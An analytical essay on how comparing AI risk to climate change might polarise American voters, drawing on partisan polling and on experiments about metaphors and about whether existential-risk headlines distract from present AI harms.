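Few issues divide American voters by party as sharply as climate change, so comparing AI with it could attract opponents as well as supporters. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether the comparison is worth that risk. Some think it is honest, because in both cases experts warn of a danger whose full effects have not yet appeared, and they expect it to persuade the left. Others expect it to make AI a left-wing cause that Republicans would oppose automatically. Trump and Sacks already use the comparison to dismiss AI warnings.

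A better comparison is hard to find, because it has to be a problem that people know and take seriously but haven't taken sides on. Some critics of the climate comparison prefer gain-of-function research on viruses. But Republicans have led the campaign against that research since the Covid-19 pandemic, so this comparison may only be partisan in the other direction. Plastic pollution could be less divisive. Congress banned microbeads without a recorded vote, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who warns about plastic in people's brains, serves in Trump's cabinet. However, the evidence that plastic pollution harms people is much weaker.

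Some people discuss AI without comparing it to another political issue. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), recalled the film "Terminator".

### How climate change became a party issue

Americans are much more divided about climate change than they used to be. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed global warming mainly on pollution from human activities. By March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, widening the gap from 20 points to 62, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

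Worry about warming also rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. An average of 49% of Democrats worried about it "a great deal" from 2009 to 2016, and the average since 2017 has been 69%. The Republican average fell from 15% to 11% over the same periods, with a low of 6% in 2026.

Other pollsters find a similar split. In March 2026, Pew found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans thought people were causing climate change, according to the National Center for Science Education's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). The gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. The parties are about as far apart on policy, with 87% of Democrats but only 31% of Republicans telling Pew that the federal government was doing too little.

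The sociologist Riley Dunlap studied the partisan split over climate change for Gallup while it was growing. Big Think's *Gallup Analysis* cites his report as evidence that voters were following their party's politicians. If so, what party leaders say about AI will matter more than which analogy campaigners choose. But politicians also follow their voters, and polls like these can't show whose views changed first.

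### Where the parties stand on AI

Republicans used to be the party more worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
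| 2024 | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% |

The gap between the parties in 2026 is only seven points, but five years earlier it was 14 points in the other direction. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have hardly changed. Pew did its latest interviews in June, so this shift began before the public alarm in September 2026 and Trump's "hoax" posts. All of the Democrats' increase since 2023 came after the 2024 survey, which suggests that Trump's return to office with a policy friendly to AI companies contributed to it.

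The apparent gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents saw at least some risk to society from AI. In mid-September, after Trump's posts, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Both results could be true if nearly everyone sees some danger but Democrats tend to think it is worse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported on a poll YouGov ran for CBS that same week, concluded that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship".

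In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to extinction. But majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and eliminating many jobs.

It is harder to say whether the gap widened after September. YouGov (2026) found around the start of June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. An Associated Press poll published in October and reported by the Los Angeles Times found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap was five points in the first poll and about 25 in the second, but the two organisations worded the question differently, so the polls can't show what effect Trump's posts had.

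Many Republicans disagree with their president about regulating AI. In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. A few weeks later, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that 61% of Republican likely voters in Georgia, and 82% of Democrats, said the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies. The result comes from one question in one state, but 61% is about twice the share of Republicans nationally who want the federal government to do more about the climate.

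Competition with China divides Americans more than the question of whether AI is dangerous. A Politico poll in September found that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). By contrast, 71% of Republicans told Gallup that news reports exaggerate global warming. An advocate of AI regulation may therefore have less trouble convincing Republicans that AI is dangerous than convincing them that a rule won't help China.

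A partisan split on AI has appeared, but it is much smaller than today's split on climate. In Georgia, the partisan gap on AI regulation is 21 points, close to the 20-point gap over the cause of global warming in 2001. This is somewhat reassuring about the present, but the AI split could widen over the next 25 years, as the climate split did after 2001.

So far neither party has a clear advantage on AI. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times, and only about half of each party's own supporters think their side would handle it better. This leaves room for unusual alliances. In September 2026 Salon reported that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, were to appear together at an event calling for human control of AI.

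Republicans and Democrats once formed alliances on climate change too. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, made a television advertisement with Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker, asking for action on warming. Three years later, while running for president, he called the advertisement probably the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

### Whether an analogy changes minds

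The best-known experiment on analogies and policy is a 2011 study of crime by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, discussed in the Institute for Law & AI review. About three-quarters of participants who read crime described as a "beast" suggested tougher enforcement, compared with just over half of those who read it described as a "virus". That difference was larger than the one between Democrats and Republicans in the study.

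Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four experiments, adding a version of the text with no metaphor and, in two of them, asking people's opinions before they read anything. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with three more experiments that did find an effect of the metaphor. They argued that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study and that researchers had to allow for this. The effect may well be real, but careful researchers can fail to detect it.

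The comparisons people make for AI correlate with their attitudes toward it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, asking them to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less. The main metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. The survey can't show that the metaphors changed anyone's mind, because someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to think of a thief.

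Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) more directly compared ways of presenting AI risk in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, testing messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public activism, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They say concern rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which has a practical interest in mobilising the public. The paper came out ten months before AI researchers' warnings of extinction reached millions of people, so the public may now respond differently.

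None of these experiments tested the comparison with climate change. A good test would give people the same warning about AI with a climate comparison, a different comparison or none, then ask whether they support a particular law. The researchers would have to report results for Democrats and Republicans separately, because a gain in one party could hide a loss in the other. They could also vary the speaker, since Republicans might react differently to the comparison if it came from a Republican senator. Until somebody does this, the predicted backlash is a reasonable guess based on the history of climate politics.

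### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other problems

Some critics object to any talk of AI catastrophe, whether or not it mentions the climate, because they think it distracts from existing problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in Nature, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of "actual risks". In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained of a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from what regulation needed to solve.

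Four researchers made the same complaint in the magazine Noema the next month. They wrote that making AI extinction a global priority seemed "likely to distract our attention from other more pressing matters outside of AI", and they listed climate change first. If they are right, advocates who cite climate change to warn about AI could be drawing attention away from climate change.

The objection depends on one worry displacing another, but a frightening headline about AI could instead make readers more interested in everything AI does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All were Americans except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

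Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what harm AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

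The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people think AI was more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points, but the evidence for this effect was weak in the third experiment.

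One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few would seem to be confirmed by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, showed no such drop. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

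This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read the headlines only once. They were also paid volunteers from an online panel. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the sample for gender and ideology, but it may differ from the public in other ways.

Critics such as Whittaker worry about regulators, whose time is more limited than the public's capacity for concern. A legislature that spends a year on extinction risk may have no time left for a law on biased hiring software, even if voters care about both. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of public warnings about extinction, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models.

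The experiments leave the Noema complaint largely unanswered. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other social issues were, but did not report the answers in their article. As a rough check, Gallup found that 39% of Americans worried a great deal about warming in 2023, when the extinction warnings first became prominent, and 44% did in March 2026. Worry might have risen further without the talk about AI, but there is no sign that AI has replaced it.
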